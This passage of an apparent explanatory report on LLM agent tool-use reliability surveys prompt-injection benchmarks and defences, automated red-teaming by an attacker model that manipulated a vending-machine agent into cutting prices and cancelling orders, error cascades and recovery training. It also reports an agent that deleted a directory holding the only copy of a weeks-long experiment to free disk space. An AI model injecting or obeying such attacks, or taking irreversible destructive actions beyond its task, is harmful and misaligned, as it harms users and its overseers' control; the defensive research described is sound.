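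OpenAI reports lower rates for its models in its own tests. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for the next model, GPT-6 Sol, as 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, so roughly 3% of the indirect attacks still worked. OpenAI describes the larger GPT-6 Astra in its system card as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

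The type of agent can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents in 129 scenarios. This is a large improvement, though 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true success rate of 1% or 2%.

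The security firm PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in such findings, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark has produced successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. There is also at least one serious case in a widely used product. Cross describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an injection extract data without the user doing anything.

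### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from tools has no authority of its own. If a tool returns an exchange rate along with an order to pay someone, the model should then use the rate and ignore the order. This training requires many examples of attacks, which labs increasingly generate automatically.

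The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside several defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works. A defender earns one for resisting the attack *and* completing the original task, so refusing to do any work earns no reward. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI reports a comparison in which GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers succeeded in 13%.

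In another trial, OpenAI tested GPT-Red against a vending machine run by an AI agent. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new $100 item for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on its benchmark of direct attacks. But the two models scored almost the same on the indirect test in Anthropic's system card (20.0% and 20.8%). Indirect attacks may be harder to train against, or GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack more than injection in general.

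A study covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) supports the second possibility. Researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH used two automated attack tools on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with three new attacks on 40 tasks. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection didn't contain more kinds of attack. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen tasks where the model was already weak, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups.

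Their alternative, PIPETTE, rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers that could revise their wording about 250 times still got through on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of tasks without attacks, up from 61.9%.

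Checking whether an action serves the user would probably stop a refund to a stranger. This check may work less well when the attacker alters the user's own task, for example by adding ten dollars to the right customer's refund. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) is a benchmark of such attacks.

### Filtering what tools return

A filter examines a response before the agent reads it and removes or blocks anything suspicious. Developers can add one without retraining the model, but it may also remove data the agent needs. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags. Against one attack on Qwen3-4B, it blocked slightly more attempts than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed only 16.2% of the users' tasks. In the refund example, the hostile response also contains the correct rate of 1.10, so a filter that discards the whole response protects the stranger's order but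 leaves the customer without her money.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with MCIP, which uses a small trained model to detect risky tool interactions. Averaged over their ten models, it reduced attack success from 40.4% to 28.7% and task completion from 56.5% to 48.9%. For GPT-5, attack success fell by less than four points and task completion by more than fourteen, so at the shop MCIP would prevent far more refunds than attacks. Some of the additional task failures occurred because MCIP blocked a parameter that the task didn't need but the malicious tool's schema required, so the call failed for lack of an argument.

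Marking a tool response as untrusted, rather than deleting it, lets the agent keep all the data, but the defence works only if the model treats marked text as untrusted. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Attackers can also test their wording against a known defence, and *NetInjectBench* cites work in which such adaptive attacks got past several defences.

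### Limiting what a call may do

The most reliable defences restrict what the model can do if an injection fools it. In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data with its source and copies the label to anything the agent derives from that data. Before each tool call, code outside the model checks the labels against a policy, which might, for example, forbid any payment that depends on text from an outside service. Microsoft's FIDES works this way, and PYMNTS describes FIDES's protection as deterministic, meaning that the policy holds whatever the model has read or decided.

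In the refund task, this policy would block every refund in another currency, because the correct amount, 88.00 dollars, depends on a rate from an outside service. The shop could have an employee approve each of these refunds, which is safe but gives up much of the benefit of using an agent. It could also write a narrower policy that takes the order number only from the shop's own records and accepts only a single number from the rate service. The planted sentence could then no longer redirect the payment, although the service could still return a false rate.

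A narrow policy takes work to write, and the developer has to know in advance what the agent will need. That is realistic for refunds but much less realistic for a general assistant that reads email and books travel. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate check that dots, OpenAI's agents of this kind, go through before they act. If a second model performs such a check and reads only the customer's request and the proposed call, the text hidden in the response can't reach it. It could still tell that the order number was wrong, but without the response it couldn't tell whether 88.00 dollars was the right amount.

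## How an error at one stage shows up at another

In most of the examples so far, the error appeared at the stage where it occurred. In a cascade, the agent carries the error forward, sometimes through several stages, before anyone sees it. By then it may look like a different kind of error.

### One error through the refund task

Suppose the shop's developer described `get_live_rate` as "Returns the exchange rate for a transaction", meaning a transaction that is happening now. A purchase from six months ago is also a transaction, so the agent picks this tool for the refund.

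| Stage | What happens | How it looks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The description omits which day's rate the tool returns | An ordinary, accurate sentence |
| Choice of tool | The agent calls `get_live_rate` | A real tool that fits its description |
| Arguments | The agent sends EUR and USD | Valid, and the right way round |
| Response | The tool returns `{"rate": 1.15}` | Today's true rate |
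| Next call | The agent calls `issue_refund("A-1047", 92.00, "USD")` | The right order, and 80.00 × 1.15 is 92.00 |
| Result | The customer gets 92.00 dollars | Four dollars too much |

The only visible sign of the problem is the amount in the last call, which looks like an argument error, but the cause is a vague sentence in a different tool's documentation. A developer who looks only at that call might tell the agent to check its arithmetic, which was already correct. Once the refund has gone out, the shop has to ask the customer for four dollars back or accept the loss.

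The same symptom can also have different sources. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 44 of these runs, an agent checked a result and wrongly approved it. The source was a wrong decision in 16 runs, a made-up fact in 16, a garbled handover between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a faulty task description in 2.

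Sometimes the error starts outside the agents. Wang and colleagues also searched the logs of 58 failed runs from a public collection in which human annotators had named the agent responsible. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the agent in charge and ended the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators had blamed an agent other than the one in charge in 21 of those 25 runs.

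### Tracing a failure back to its source

In ToolRobustBench, the benchmark of single tool calls described earlier, Zheng and colleagues trace failures using a program with fixed rules instead of a model's judgment.

1. It gives the failure an observed error label, using a fixed order of checks: whether there is a call, whether its format is valid, whether the tool name exists, whether it is the right tool, whether the required arguments are present, whether their values are right, and whether the execution or the agent's judgment afterwards succeeded.
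2. It compares this label with two lists for the perturbation family in question. One contains the errors that the perturbation should cause directly, and the other contains allowed spillovers, which are errors that may follow at a later stage.
3. If the label is an allowed spillover, the program walks back to the earliest stage that could have produced it and records that stage as the source. Otherwise the observed error counts as the source.
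4. If the source is on neither list, the program flags a boundary violation, a sign that the perturbation may have affected something it wasn't meant to.

The program checks the tool before the arguments, so if the first failed check set the label, every call to the wrong tool would be labeled as a wrong tool. Yet Zheng and colleagues' example of a cascade is a wrong tool that shows up as a wrong argument. Either the program uses the order of the checks in some other way, or some of these calls went to the right tool.

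The cascade rate for a perturbation family is

cascade rate = (failures whose observed error differs from the source error) / (all failures)

| Perturbation | Failures | Cascade rate | Most common source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime environment | 944 | 0.638 | Runtime failure (97.6%) |
| Tool interface | 247 | 0.352 | Wrong tool (89.1%) |
| User intent | 917 | 0.108 | Wrong tool (89.9%) |
| Tool output | 2,198 | 0.003 | Wrong argument (91.7%) |

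Part of the difference comes from where each perturbation enters. A renamed tool affects the agent before it chooses, so the error can still surface in the arguments or the result. Altered output reaches the agent after the call, when it only has to read the response and report the result, so there is no later stage at which the error could appear. But position can't explain all of the difference, because user requests come as early as tool names and have a much lower rate.

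Zheng and colleagues' explanation for the runtime rate doesn't fit their own figures. They attribute it to runtime feedback arriving late, when it can expose earlier mistakes in the choice of tool or the arguments. But if 97.6% of these failures started with a runtime failure, at most 2.4% can have started with a wrong tool or argument. At least 61.4% must be the opposite case, where a runtime fault looked like some other error. In the earlier example of a cached rate that arrives just before a timeout, the developer would see a wrong refund instead of a timeout.

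These rates also depend on the researchers' lists. In three of the four families, the cascade rate is exactly the share of failures whose label was on the list of allowed spillovers, so a longer list could have produced a higher rate. The program is also given the perturbation, whereas a developer investigating a real failure has to find out what went wrong.

The rate of 0.003 for altered output would probably be much higher in a longer task. Each ToolRobustBench task needs only one call, so a misread response can't affect a later call. In the refund task, the agent passes a misread rate directly to `issue_refund`.

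### Testing whether the source is right

If the program has found the true source, correcting the error there should fix the result. Zheng and colleagues checked this for 98 failures.

| Type of failure | Failures | Fixed by correcting the source |
|---|---|---|
| A single error | 48 | 48 |
| A source error with later symptoms | 28 | 23 |
| Several independent errors | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 98 | 71 |

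The total of 72% is less informative than the middle row, because it includes the first and third results, which are almost true by definition. Correcting the only error in a call is bound to fix it, and correcting one of several independent errors leaves the others in place. In the middle row, the correction worked in 23 of 28 cases. This is good evidence that the program usually finds the source of a cascade, although the sample is small.

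However, none of the runtime failures in the sample recovered. Zheng and colleagues explain that these tasks also require a separate judgment after the call, which correcting the call can't supply. This explanation is sensible, but it means the test doesn't support the tracing of runtime failures, which account for about three-quarters of the cascades in the benchmark. On 30 deliberately ambiguous cases, human reviewers agreed with the program's labels 74.2% of the time.

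Two more experiments, each using GPT-5.4-mini on 30 tasks, tested whether the labels help developers choose a fix. In the first, the researchers had changed the tool interface, and the labels pointed to the choice of tool. Listing familiar aliases next to the changed names raised the number of successful tasks from 21 to all 30. In the second, they had changed the users' requests. The labels again pointed mostly to the choice of tool, although some failures looked like argument errors. Telling the model to reason step by step about the arguments left the number of successful tasks at 21.

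Both results are what the labels predict, but neither is a demanding test. An alias largely undoes the renaming, so it is no surprise that it helped. In the second experiment, one prompt about arguments didn't work, though 30 tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit. The experiment doesn't show that a fix aimed at the choice of tool would have worked. A better test would try both fixes on both sets of tasks.

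### Two faults at once

Real tools can have both vague documentation and unreliable responses, so Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of perturbations, each drawn from two different families. They used 16 tasks for each model, pair and severity. The figures are average success rates.

| Severity | Both faults | The harder fault alone | Average of the two faults alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.448 | 0.621 | 0.754 |
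| Heavy | 0.200 | 0.292 | 0.507 |

Two faults together lowered the success rate more than the harder fault alone, which would be expected even if the faults were independent. A fairer comparison is between the combined success rate and the product of the two separate rates, which is roughly what independent faults would produce. The average success rates for the easier fault alone, inferred from the table, were 0.887 at medium severity and 0.722 at heavy severity.

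Medium: 0.621 × 0.887 ≈ 0.551

Heavy: 0.292 × 0.722 ≈ 0.211

At medium severity, agents did about ten points worse than this estimate, which assumes the faults are independent, so the faults seem to have made each other worse. At heavy severity, the result was close to the estimate. The estimate is rough because it multiplies averages over different pairs and models.

The most damaging combinations paired competing values in the response with either similar tools or a contradictory request. A likely reason is that a clear request normally helps the agent interpret a confusing response. If the rate service returns rates for two days, an agent that knows the purchase was on 2 March can pick the right one, but it has no basis for choosing if the customer has also mentioned a second date.

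Two of the pairs appeared to help. Vague descriptions combined with distracting requests scored 11.4 points higher at heavy severity than the harder of the two alone, and missing details combined with variable runtime behaviour scored 7.7 points higher at medium severity. Zheng and colleagues don't consider these real improvements. When a single fault already causes most tasks to fail, a second can't lower the score much further. A second fault may also produce an explicit error message that makes the problem easier to recognise. The combined tests used only selected versions of each perturbation, which may have been easier than the average baseline version. Chance could also play a part, since each figure covers only 112 attempts.

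The five pairs aren't a representative sample, because the researchers left out combinations on which nearly every attempt failed. They also left out many that paired altered output with a runtime fault, since an error message can replace the response they wanted to alter.

### The arithmetic of chained calls

Even a small error rate per call becomes a large one over a chain. If each call succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task, then n calls all succeed with probability pⁿ. For ten calls at 95% reliability,

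0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599

so the agent completes only 59.9% of its tasks. If it catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the probability becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

If half of the errors are repaired, the probability of success is 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 77.6%, the same as if the agent had made half as many errors.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the first formula around to find how many steps a model can take before its success rate falls to s:

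H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, the result is about 14 steps at 95% reliability, 27 at 97.5% and 69 at 99%. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% therefore makes the chain about five times as long. Sinha and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, because it assumes that all steps are equally reliable and independent, and that the model never corrects itself.

Independence means that one call's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. Shared causes break this assumption. Suppose that every call fails in the 5% of tasks that depend on a tool with false documentation, and that no call fails in the other tasks. The average call is still 95% reliable, but the agent completes 95% of its ten-call tasks, while the simple formula gives 59.9%. Retrying doesn't help with the remaining 5%, because the agent reads the same false documentation each time, so the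 repair formula overestimates how many failures retries fix.

Silent errors mainly reduce the share of errors an agent repairs, because it can repair only those it notices. If one error in five produces a message, and the agent repairs all of those but none of the others, its success rate over ten calls is 0.96¹⁰, or 66.5%, instead of 77.6%. The unnoticed errors also stay in the context, where they can affect later calls.

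In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), models had to calculate MD5, a standard algorithm that condenses a text into a short code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. Some arithmetic slips were random, and a majority vote over several attempts could remove them. But one error, in which the model skipped part of the sequence, kept recurring at the same point, so a vote is unlikely to remove it.

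Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant over a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a person would need for the task, which gives every agent a half-life. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't distinguish a constant risk from a falling one. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same curve as a falling risk, because the hard tasks fail early and only the easy ones are left.

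Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao applied this idea to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. One version of the data was evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models. In a newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. So there is not yet a good reason to replace the constant rate in the formula with a particular rising or falling one.

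### How errors spread in long tasks

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly one error predicts the next, using the chance that the next step is wrong. The data are records of agents fixing software and operating a computer terminal, with each step labelled correct or incorrect. A step counted as incorrect only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.

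| Task | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These figures show how far independence can mislead. If only the previous step matters, the long-run share w of wrong steps in software engineering satisfies

w = 0.030(1 − w) + 0.404w

which gives w ≈ 0.048. An average step is therefore about 95% reliable, as in the ten-call example. With independent errors, ten steps in a row would all be correct 61% of the time. With the measured rates, the figure is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. More runs get through without any error, but a run that goes wrong is likely to go wrong again.

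Hard tasks and weak models produce more errors at every step, so the table doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Rahman and colleagues therefore had a language model label each error as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were the most common kind of error, but only 35% of them were fresh, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. A second model's labels matched the first's only moderately well.

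An error can spread in two ways. In the first, the agent reasons correctly from a wrong value, as it did when it multiplied 80.00 by 1.15. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) examines one run of a 64-step addition task. The first error came at step 14, the first time the model lacked an earlier value it needed. Missing values caused 19 wrong steps, and another 26 were wrong because they built on those. The model made no separate mistakes in its calculations.

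Past errors also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated its own previous total correctly, so errors carried over from earlier turns didn't count. Then they replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were affected too.

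Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this second effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may therefore matter less for the many current agents that reason this way, although the task was artificial. Reasoning protects less against the first kind of spread, because a model that adds correctly to a wrong total still gets a wrong total.

Wang and colleagues measured the gap between an error and its symptom in 88 of the failed multi-agent runs. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap was 67% of the run's length. Part of this gap comes from counting the final answer or the end of the run as the symptom. Of all 95 runs, 68 contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. The sample contained only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents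 catch an error in time. Humans also didn't systematically check Claude's annotations, though in 59% of the 88 runs Claude placed the source of the error within one step of the mistake that human annotators had judged decisive.

Finding the original error is hard even with the full record of a run. According to Rahman and colleagues, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct on its own. They asked six large models to find the first mistake, and the best score was 26.8% of failed runs in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding the first error in the longest quarter of runs. Rafi and Kim (2026) report better results in *FALAT* from tracing which steps depend on which, then judging whether correcting a suspected step would be enough for the run to succeed. This check resembles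 the repair test in ToolRobustBench but covers a whole run instead of one call.

Some errors never produce a visible symptom. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their records, three-quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark counted as successes. In one of these runs, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished building the project and passed.

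## Noticing a failed call and recovering from it

An agent can keep an error from spreading if it notices the error, diagnoses the cause and responds appropriately. It can fail at any of these steps. For example, it may overlook a bad rate, mistake an outage for a wrong argument, or correctly conclude that the rate service is down but then make up a rate.

Suppose an agent detects a share d of all faults, diagnoses a share g of those it detects, and responds correctly to a share r of those it diagnoses. It then recovers from a share

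d × g × r

of all faults. At 60%, 70% and 90%, that is about 38%, and even perfect responses would raise it only to 42%. The formula ignores luck, which matters because an agent that retries every failed call will recover from many timeouts without diagnosing anything.

### Matching the response to the cause

In the refund task, each kind of response fits a different cause.

| Cause | What the agent sees | Response that fits |
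|---|---|---|
| The rate service times out | An error message | Retry the call |
| The agent swapped the two currencies | A rate of 0.9091 and no error | Repair the call |
| The agent called `get_live_rate` | A plausible rate and no error | Switch to the other tool |
| The service returns a rate from its cache | A plausible rate and no error | Cross-check with a second source |
| The order record has no purchase date | An empty field | Ask the customer or the shop |
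| No source has historical rates | An error from every source | Stop and explain |

Retrying makes sense after a timeout because the problem is in the service, which may recover within a few seconds. With the swapped currencies, the error is in the call itself, so the agent would send `get_exchange_rate("USD", "EUR", "2026-03-02")` again and get 0.9091 again. It might even take the second answer as confirmation of the first.

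Retrying `issue_refund` after a timeout is dangerous because the first call may already have gone through, and a second would bring the total refunded to 176.00 dollars. The error message can be identical to the rate service's, so the agent also has to consider what the tool does.

### Five hazards and twelve models

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a benchmark that tests recovery over whole tasks. Its 1,106 tasks cover everyday subjects such as shopping, budgets and appointments, and most need four tools. A language model wrote the tasks and tools, then added one of five kinds of fault, or hazard, to each task. Software and human reviewers checked that there was still at least one way to reach the correct answer.

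The refund examples below are invented, and the accuracy figures are shares of tasks solved.

| Hazard | What it could look like in the refund task | Average of 12 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The rate arrives as "1.10 USD" inside another field | 0.581 | 0.750 |
| Specification drift | The documentation is out of date, and the tool now expects `day` instead of `date` | 0.423 | 0.518 |
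| Execution failure | The service times out | 0.326 | 0.457 |
| Cross-source conflict | Two rate services disagree | 0.319 | 0.460 |
| Invocation error | The agent sends the right date, but the software drops it on the way to the tool | 0.260 | 0.353 |

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite scored highest over all tasks, with 0.513. GPT-5.4 scored 0.453, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.410 and Kimi-K2.6 came last with 0.212. Five models also attempted a sample of 200 tasks without the hazards and scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher, so the tasks themselves weren't the main difficulty.

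Tian and colleagues define an invocation error as one where the agent chose the right tool but something between the agent and the tool changed the call. The low score for these errors therefore reflects how well models notice and work around such a change more than how well they write calls. Tian and colleagues instead conclude from it that models are better at interpreting results than at generating correct calls. The hazards also affect different groups of tasks, and the paper doesn't give each group's score without hazards, so some groups may have been harder to begin with.

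Average accuracy across the models fell from 0.42 on tasks needing up to three tools to 0.39 with four and 0.34 with five or more. Tian and colleagues attribute this to mishandled faults corrupting later steps, which fits what other studies have found about long chains. The limit of ten rounds, with only one action in each, may also contribute. A task with four tools needed five rounds for the calls and the final answer, which left five for recovery, and longer tasks left fewer.

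### What agents do after the first failure

After the first failed call, the models retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases and gave up at once in fewer than 12%. Neither retrying nor switching tools predicted success. Doubao and the much weaker GPT-4o both retried often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash switched tools more often and scored in the middle. Across the twelve models, accuracy was also only weakly correlated (0.33) with the number of calls per available tool.

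These habits partly reflect the prompt, which tells the agent to retry a failed tool or use another one, so it's unsurprising that few agents stopped immediately.

Tian and colleagues also sorted all 8,130 failed attempts by what the agent did.

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Ineffective continuation: the agent keeps calling tools but doesn't recover | 48.6% |
| Early abandonment: it stops soon after the error or gives an invalid answer | 26.7% |
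| Wrong final answer despite using the tools | 13.4% |
| Too little use of the available tools | 11.3% |

The boundaries between these types depend on median numbers of calls, so other cut-offs would change the exact shares, but the differences between models are large enough to be informative. GPT-4o continued without success in 73% of its failures, whereas Doubao abandoned the task early in 58%. A limit on retries might reduce GPT-4o's wasted calls, but Doubao would probably gain more from a rule requiring it to try another approach before stopping.

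### A hint against ten more rounds

For one experiment in the study, five models retried the tasks they had failed in the 200-task sample. In one version, the model received a short hint about what was wrong with the tools. In the other, it received ten more rounds and a record of its failed attempt, but no hint.

The hint raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while the extra rounds raised it by 3.5 to 11.5. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the published scores imply it had failed 103 of the 200 tasks. It solved 71 of these with the hint and 7 with the extra rounds. Across the five models, the hint recovered about 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the hazards.

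Tian and colleagues found that the models were capable of fixing most of these failures, and that information helped far more than additional attempts. They conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck, but their results don't fully support this, for several reasons.

Both kinds of help came only after the experimenters knew the agent had failed, which sets detection to 100% in the earlier formula. A shop has no such signal when a refund of 87.20 dollars goes through without an error message, and an agent that never suspects a problem won't ask for a hint. The experiment therefore can't show whether detection or diagnosis is the bigger obstacle in ordinary use.

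The hint may also contain facts that the agent had no means of finding. If two rate services disagree and nothing in their responses shows which one is out of date, an agent that needs a hint to identify the faulty service isn't necessarily bad at diagnosis. The study's prompts also allow a hint to specify which fields a call requires or to ask for a value in another form, which suggests that some hints went beyond naming the hazard and could have provided part of the repair.

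The two conditions also differed in their rules. In the condition without a hint, the prompt allows only one retry for each failed tool. If the same rule applied during the ten extra rounds, an agent couldn't have kept trying a service that failed twice, however many rounds remained.

A better test would give the agent only the name of the hazard, and compare this with a hint of the same length that names the wrong hazard. The prompts allow for giving only the name, but the paper has no separate results for it. Another useful comparison would be to have people diagnose the fault from the same record the agent had. If they couldn't do it either, the tools would need to return more information, and better reasoning wouldn't help much.

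### Training agents with faulty tools

Several researchers have tried to teach recovery directly. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to imitate written examples of recovery. Three newer studies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes the choices from its more successful attempts more likely. They are *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), *Bench2Robust* and *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; first released as *When Simulation Lies*).

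The table gives one model from each study. The first figure in each pair is from the comparison model in the second column.

| Study and model | Compared with | Training data | Success with faults | Success without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Same training without noise | Attempts with and without noise | 22.1% → 25.9% | 28.6% → 29.9% |
| *Bench2Robust*, Qwen3-4B | Untrained model | 937 customer-service tasks | 20.1% → 26.4% | 64.3% → 64.5% |
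| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Same training on clean tasks | About 4,000 altered tasks | 32.3% → 41.2% | 63.8% → 64.3% |
| Vuddanti and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained model | Over 50,000 examples | 21.8% → 79.8% of failures recovered | No separate figure |

The three reinforcement-learning studies found no loss in performance on tasks without tool failures, which is encouraging because a shop's tools work most of the time. *PALADIN* reports a much larger gain, but it isn't comparable with the others because it measures the share of failures that an agent recovered from, and the system also had help during the test.

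### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

Chen and colleagues used a language model to add noise to users' requests and tool responses. The kinds of noise were much the same as in AgentNoiseBench, the framework described earlier. The agent first trained without noise. Whenever its success rate with noise came within five points of its rate without noise, the training added noise to a larger share of attempts, up to half.

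The training algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with others on the same task:

A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the reward for the attempt, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. Chen and colleagues put clean and noisy attempts in separate groups. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four noisy ones does. If all eight attempts were in one group, every success would have A = 1 and every failure A = −1. In separate groups, the noisy success has A ≈ 1.73 and each noisy failure has A ≈ −0.58. Training therefore encourages a rare recovery more strongly and penalises the model less for failing when its tools were broken.

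The mix of noisy and noise-free training attempts matters a great deal. On food-delivery tasks with noise, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 21.5% after the full training and 16.0% after training without noise. When every training attempt was noisy, it solved only 13.3%, barely more than the 11.8% it solved before training.

Averaged over the six test domains, ordinary reinforcement learning alone raised this model's score under noise from 14.9% to 22.1%, so adding noise to the training accounted for roughly a third of the total improvement. But ordinary training didn't make the model more stable, since noise reduced its success by 23% both before and after. Training with noise cut that loss to 14%.

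It is less clear that the trained model learned to diagnose faults. Chen and colleagues examined 23 retail tasks that the trained model solved under noise but the untrained model did not. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but never took the final action. In one case, it confirmed that a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse, then started recommending desk lamps. Training seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model on its task after an interruption.

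### Practising when to retry, switch or stop

If an environment injects faults at random, an agent that always retries can look skilled only because the next call happens to work. *Bench2Robust* addresses this by setting in advance which response each training task requires. Each task follows one of three scenarios. The agent has to retry if no tool is blocked, switch tools if one of several equivalent tools is blocked, and hand the task to a person if every usable path is blocked.

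Apart from these blocked tools, each call had a 40% chance of one of nine faults. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with DAPO, a related reinforcement-learning algorithm, and introduced the three scenarios gradually. An attempt that completed the task earned a reward of up to 1, while an incomplete attempt earned up to 0.3 for correct required actions. Long or repetitive attempts earned less.

The researchers also added what they call Bayesian Tool Memory to the agent's instructions. It lists substitutes for each tool, rules for recovery, and estimates of how often tasks succeed after a given error in a given tool. The results on 402 new tasks were as follows.

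| Agent | With faults | Without faults |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 64.3% |
| Untrained, with memory | 36.9% | 65.3% |
| Trained, without memory | 26.4% | 64.5% |
| Trained, with memory | 40.8% | 63.9% |

The memory helped more than the training, and its simplest parts, the rules and substitutes, produced most of the gain. In a separate comparison that included the training tasks, these two parts alone raised the untrained model's success rate from 23.2% to 33.7%. Adding estimates from earlier attempts raised it to 37.8%, and updating those estimates during the test raised it to 41.6%. Updating them requires knowing whether each task succeeded, which a shop often won't know until a customer complains. But a developer can write a few rules and a list of substitutes without training a model.

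The memory worked best when the tool returned an error message. For timeouts, it raised the untrained model's success rate from 12.4% to 32.5%. With silently altered values, it lowered the rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, although training then raised it to 39.8%. Rules such as "retry first, then switch" can't help an agent that has no reason to think a call failed.

A 40% fault rate is deliberately severe. When only 5% of calls were faulty, training and memory together raised success from 53.2% to 62.2%. The study provides almost no evidence about whether agents stop when a task is impossible, because its test didn't reward them for doing so.

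### Learning to persist

Zhou and colleagues altered the training tasks with 16 kinds of change, such as typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading information about a tool's cost. This is domain randomisation, a method from robotics in which a robot trains in many varied simulations so that it is more likely to work in the real world. They left runtime errors out of the training, then tested whether the model could handle them.

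The table compares four versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, with success rates worked out from the paper's clean scores and drops.

| Training | Clean tasks | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction training only | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

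Zhou and colleagues emphasise the last two rows, where training on the altered tasks closed about 27% of the gap between clean and faulty conditions. That gain looks more modest against the first row, because training on clean tasks had made the model worse at handling runtime errors, and about half of the improvement only undid that damage. As the second row shows, developers who train agents only on flawless examples risk making them worse at handling such errors.

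After training, the model was more persistent, but a larger share of its failures came from wrong calls. Out of 1,194 tests with runtime errors, it gave up without another call in about 240, down from 380, and made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428.

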